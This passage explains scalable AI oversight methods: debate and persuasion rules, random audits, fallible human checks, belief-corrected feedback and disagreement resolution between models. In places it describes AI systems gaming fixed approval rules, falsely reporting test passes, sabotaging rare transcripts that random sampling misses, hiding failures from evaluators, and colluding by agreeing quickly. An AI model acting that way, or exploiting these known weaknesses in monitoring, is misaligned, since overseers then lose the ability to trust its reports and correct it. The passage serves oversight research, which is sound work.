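A judge who took the evidence at face value would always see one working part and one broken part, and would have no reason to favour either side. The rule distinguishes between replies because of what the opponent didn't show. If the presenter shows part 1 and the opponent answers with part 3, part 2 must work, since the opponent would have won by showing it broken. The program is then 75% likely to be good. If the opponent shows that part 2 is broken, the program is only 20% likely to be good. A judge with the table doesn't need to do this reasoning.

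Some people may reason this way already. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine arguing about which of two television channels is better, using an expert's daily reports. The other side had just cited Tuesday's report. Wednesday's and Thursday's reports were equally good replies, but 69% of the students chose Wednesday's, perhaps because skipping Wednesday would suggest that its report favored the other side. But the students were choosing what to say, so their answers don't show that judges draw this inference.

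The judge no longer has to allow for selection, but the designer of the rule has to know which parts exist, how much each matters, and what the two sides know and want. An AI can also game a fixed rule, because it may have written the program under review, whereas Glazer and Rubinstein take the program as given. The grouping rule approves a quarter of bad programs if their faults are random, but an AI trained against the rule could learn to get only parts 4 and 5 working and would then always win approval. If the overseer drew the groups at random after the AI had finished the program, that program would pass only 40% of the time, and good programs would still always pass.

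Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a procedure that makes no mistakes. The presenter names three parts that it says work, and the opponent wins by proving that one of them is broken. This resembles the earlier debate in which an AI had to state a result for every test, and both depend on an opponent who can find the false claim.

### What a judge gains by committing

A judge who reasoned perfectly would not need to be bound by the best debate rule. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the rule is also an equilibrium, because following it is the judge's best response when both debaters expect the judge to do so. Their 2004 paper, *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, proves a similar result for a listener who can check one of two facts. The same was true of Dye's threshold, where the estimate a rational judge would reach after silence was also the best one to announce in advance.

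Announcing the rule can still help, because the debate has other equilibria. In one that Glazer and Rubinstein call particularly natural, the presenter shows its lowest-numbered working part, and the opponent tries to show the next broken part after it. The judge infers the state of the parts they skipped and makes seven mistakes instead of three. The announced rule also helps a judge who doesn't reason perfectly, because the judge can follow it instead of working out what the evidence implies.

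*Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) points out that the senders in such models care only about persuading, regardless of the truth. In its own model, the sender also wants to inform the receiver. Even a small desire to persuade can then cause a large loss of information if the sender can't commit to a communication strategy in advance. This sender may be closer to an AI system with partly honest goals.

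The judge also benefits from commitment when the presenter designs the test, as in Bayesian persuasion. In the earlier example, 30% of systems were safe, the overseer approved any system at least 50% likely to be safe, and the presenter's best test left the overseer right 70% of the time. If the overseer could bind itself to approve only systems at least 99% likely to be safe, the presenter's best test would pass all 30 safe systems in 100 and only about 0.3 unsafe ones, making the overseer right 99.7% of the time. However, the overseer would be tempted to approve a system that was 60% likely to be safe, and a presenter that expected this would go back to an easier test. And if no available test is accurate enough to reach 99%, the overseer will reject everything.

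All of this assumes that the overseer knows what the presenter wants. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2023) considers a receiver who knows neither the sender's preferences nor the full range of information it could supply. Under several criteria for handling that uncertainty, the best rule is always a quota. For example, the overseer might approve 30 of every 100 systems. A presenter that wants approvals would gain nothing by calling every system safe, because it could affect only which 30 get through. But a quota requires the overseer to make many similar decisions and to choose a sensible number. If only 20 systems in 100 are safe, a quota of 30 lets through at least ten unsafe ones.

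### Tests drawn by the overseer

A speaker's choice of evidence can be useful if the judge holds chosen evidence to a higher standard. In the 2004 paper, Glazer and Rubinstein consider a request with two scores, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The judge should accept the request if the scores add up to at least 1, but can check only one of them. A judge who always checks the first score and accepts if it is at least 1/2 is wrong 25% of the time. Letting the speaker choose which score is checked, with the same standard, leaves the error rate at 25%. Raising the standard to 2/3 lowers it to about 17%, and no other rule does better.

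In other cases, the listener does best by choosing at random what to check. In another of their examples, there are three yes-or-no facts, and the listener should accept if at least two are favourable. The speaker names two facts as favourable, and the listener checks one of them at random. Only a speaker with exactly one favourable fact can mislead the listener, and that speaker succeeds half the time. The listener is therefore wrong in 19% of cases, compared with at least 25% under any rule without randomness.

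Random checks help much more in the earlier example of ten software tests, where a sound program passes each test with probability 0.9 and a faulty one with probability 0.6. The judge again approves any program that seems at least 70% likely to be sound.

| What the judge sees | Sound programs approved | Faulty programs approved | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes picked by the AI, naive judge | 100% | 99% | 51% |
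| Three passes picked by the AI, aware judge | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Three tests drawn at random | 73% | 22% | 76% |
| Seven tests drawn at random | 85% | 16% | 85% |
| All ten tests | 74% | 5% | 84% |

With three random tests, the judge approves only if all three pass, because a program with two passes and one failure is 36% likely to be sound. The judge also reaches better verdicts from three random results than from up to six results chosen by two opposing presenters, where 67% of verdicts were correct.

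Random sampling makes the naive calculation correct, so the judge doesn't have to know or correct for how the AI would have selected evidence. The overseer needs a complete list of the tests and their results, and the AI must not be able to edit that list or predict which tests the overseer will draw. The judge still has to read the results accurately.

The overseer can also use random checks to keep a full report honest. If the AI claims nine passes when the program has six, as in the earlier debate example, rerunning three tests at random exposes a false result 71% of the time. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, work out when such a lie stops paying, in a model of one AI agent auditing another's claims. Let V be what the AI gains from an approval it doesn't deserve, L what it loses if caught, and p the chance of catching it. If true and false reports cost the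 same to write, lying doesn't pay when

$$p\ge\frac{V}{V+L}$$

If the overseer has a 71% chance of catching a false report, a penalty of 0.41 times the gain from that report is enough to deter it. If only one reported result in 100 is false and the overseer reruns one, the penalty has to be 99 times the gain. A penalty that large would do a lot of damage whenever the overseer wrongly accused an honest AI.

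The main weakness of random sampling is that it often misses rare faults. If an agent sabotages its work in one of 1,000 transcripts, an overseer who reads 100 at random has only a 10% chance of seeing it. A capable helper could do much better at selecting which transcripts to read, if the overseer had reason to trust the helper.

### Checks that a person may carry out wrongly

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse a reviewer who tests an AI's claim with a series of small checks and sometimes makes mistakes. Let q be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly, and c a lower limit on the chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a check done wrongly always passes, so a false claim passes each check with probability at most

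$$\bar q=1-c\,(1-q)$$

An honest AI may also fail to give an adequate answer, so let a be a lower limit on the chance that it succeeds. The reviewer rejects the claim after any failed check and accepts it after n passes. If the limits are the same for every check, then

$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{false claim})\le\bar q^{\,n}\qquad\qquad P(\text{accept}\mid\text{true claim})\ge(ac)^n$$

More checks therefore protect against false claims but give a true claim more chances to fail. Suppose a correct check catches a false claim half the time, and the AI and the reviewer are each 99% reliable:

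| Number of checks | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.3% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 88.6% |

If the overseer wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, only five checks will guarantee both.

Several small checks can be better than one harder, complete check. Zhang and colleagues give the example of verifying a matrix product, either by multiplying the matrices by hand or by doing five quick randomised checks that take the same total effort. The chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2% with the full multiplication and 3.3% with the quick checks. These figures depend on assumed rates of human error, and the advantage disappears if the full multiplication is somewhat easier than they assumed.

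The method assumes a known limit on misreading rather than accurate reading, and that limit may be hard to establish. It has to hold even against an AI that answers truthfully but in a way that makes the check harder. Zhang and colleagues note that an average success rate from a study wouldn't prove that it does, and they haven't tested the method on people.

Rare faults are a problem here too. If a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one, checking a requirement at random finds the conflict at most 1% of the time. With a reviewer who is 90% reliable, the schedule must pass 332 random checks before the upper bound on the chance of false acceptance falls below 5%. By then, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is practically zero. Checking the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would miss the conflict 1% of the time if the reviewer's mistakes were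 independent. Random draws therefore make most sense for lists that are too long to read.

The objection that checking a few claims can make a debate's verdict worse applies only to judges who misinterpret what a check shows. Checking can't hurt a judge who reasons correctly, on average, because that judge could always ignore the result. But in the software example, a naive judge who reruns the AI's three chosen tests and counts them as three further passes goes from 77% to 92% confidence, although those tests were bound to pass again. A dishonest debater could similarly invite the judge to verify claims that are true but irrelevant, and an honest debater could lose credit if a check rejects a claim over an unimportant detail.

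Zhang and colleagues count a passed check as evidence only if a false claim had a known chance of failing it, which avoids the problem of uninformative checks. The reviewer may still follow up suspicions, provided that each round has a fixed probability of being a random check. Their simulations suggest why the rule matters. One AI questioned another about its answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, without having to use such checks. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6, it accepted 32% of wrong initial answers unchanged and 25% of right ones. The difference could be chance, but there was no sign that Haiku was more likely to accept right answers.

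### Correcting labels for what the evaluator believed

Another approach leaves the evaluators as they are and reinterprets their feedback. Lang and Forré, in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball could interpret their approval as approval of grasping, rather than of what the hand actually did.

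Their model describes behaviour by features, such as whether an installation failed. Let R(ω) be how much the evaluator values feature ω, λ(s, ω) how strongly the feature is present in the AI's actual behaviour s, and ε(o, ω) how strongly the evaluator believes it is present after seeing observation o. The evaluator's rating and the true value are

$$V(o)=\sum_{\omega}\varepsilon(o,\omega)\,R(\omega)\qquad\qquad G(s)=\sum_{\omega}\lambda(s,\omega)\,R(\omega)$$

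The developer uses the ratings and the beliefs to solve for R, and then calculates the true value of what the AI did.

This can fix the earlier installation example. The evaluator rated a visible failure at −4 and a silent log at −2, because they thought there was a 50% chance that the log hid a failure. Suppose the developer knows this and knows that the drivers alone are worth 1 point. The −4 rating then implies that a failure subtracts 5 points. If hiding a failure adds h points, the silent log's rating gives 1 + 0.5(−5 + h) = −2, so h = −1. The developer can now score hidden failures correctly, at −5, and the AI no longer gains by hiding them.

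A wrong belief model can bring the problem back. If the developer thinks the evaluator's suspicion is 75% when it is 50%, the same calculation gives h = +1. The developer then concludes that the evaluator likes hidden errors, and training rewards the AI for hiding them. In this example, any estimate above 60% has that effect.

The developer has to know which features matter to the evaluator, what the evaluator believes after each observation, and which features the AI's behaviour had. The last of these requires a record of the hidden failures. A developer with such a record could show it to the evaluator, so the method is most useful when evaluators lack the time or skill to read it.

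The feedback must also cover enough different beliefs. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator rates four pieces of code, one of which has a security vulnerability that the evaluator doesn't notice. The developer can't tell from these ratings how the evaluator feels about vulnerabilities, and the learned reward could even be higher for code that has them. Adding a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice solves this, even though the evaluator still misreads the other one. In general, the developer can recover the true values if every real combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator believed were present.

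Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to know a person's beliefs exactly. They prove that a broader model also works if it can represent everything the true model can and the feedback still determines the answer. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this. It would also make the correction depend on an AI helper's account of what people believe.

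### Letting AI systems settle their disagreements

The judge could also leave most of the argument to the AI systems. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models that disagreed about a question look for the crux, the specific point behind their disagreement. In each round, either model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The models stopped when they agreed or after five rounds, and a weaker model then gave the verdict. In the debates used for comparison, neither side could change its answer.

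Across 12 combinations of models and question sets, the judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate, a gain of 12.9 points. Disagreement resolution did better in 10 of the 12 combinations. The gain was 21.3 points for one pair of models and only 4.3 for the other.

The judge rarely had to decide the smaller question that the method was meant to give it, because both pairs of models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases and had to choose between two answers in only 12 others. The result therefore depended almost entirely on the models being judged. On average, the stronger model in each pair was right 64.6% of the time before any discussion, so adopting its first answer would have been slightly more accurate than using the method.

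This removes most of the judge's need to read accurately but makes the judge rely much more on the presenters. Jiang and colleagues assume both models are honest, and warn of "agreement traps", in which both settle on a wrong answer. Two models trained to win approval might learn to agree quickly, since this judge almost never rejected an agreement. When Jiang and colleagues tried stronger judges with one of the pairs, debate did better by about 3 points, so the advantage may not last as judges improve.

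They also tested only questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly at the start. If both models make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to resolve, and two copies of one model would probably make the same mistakes often.
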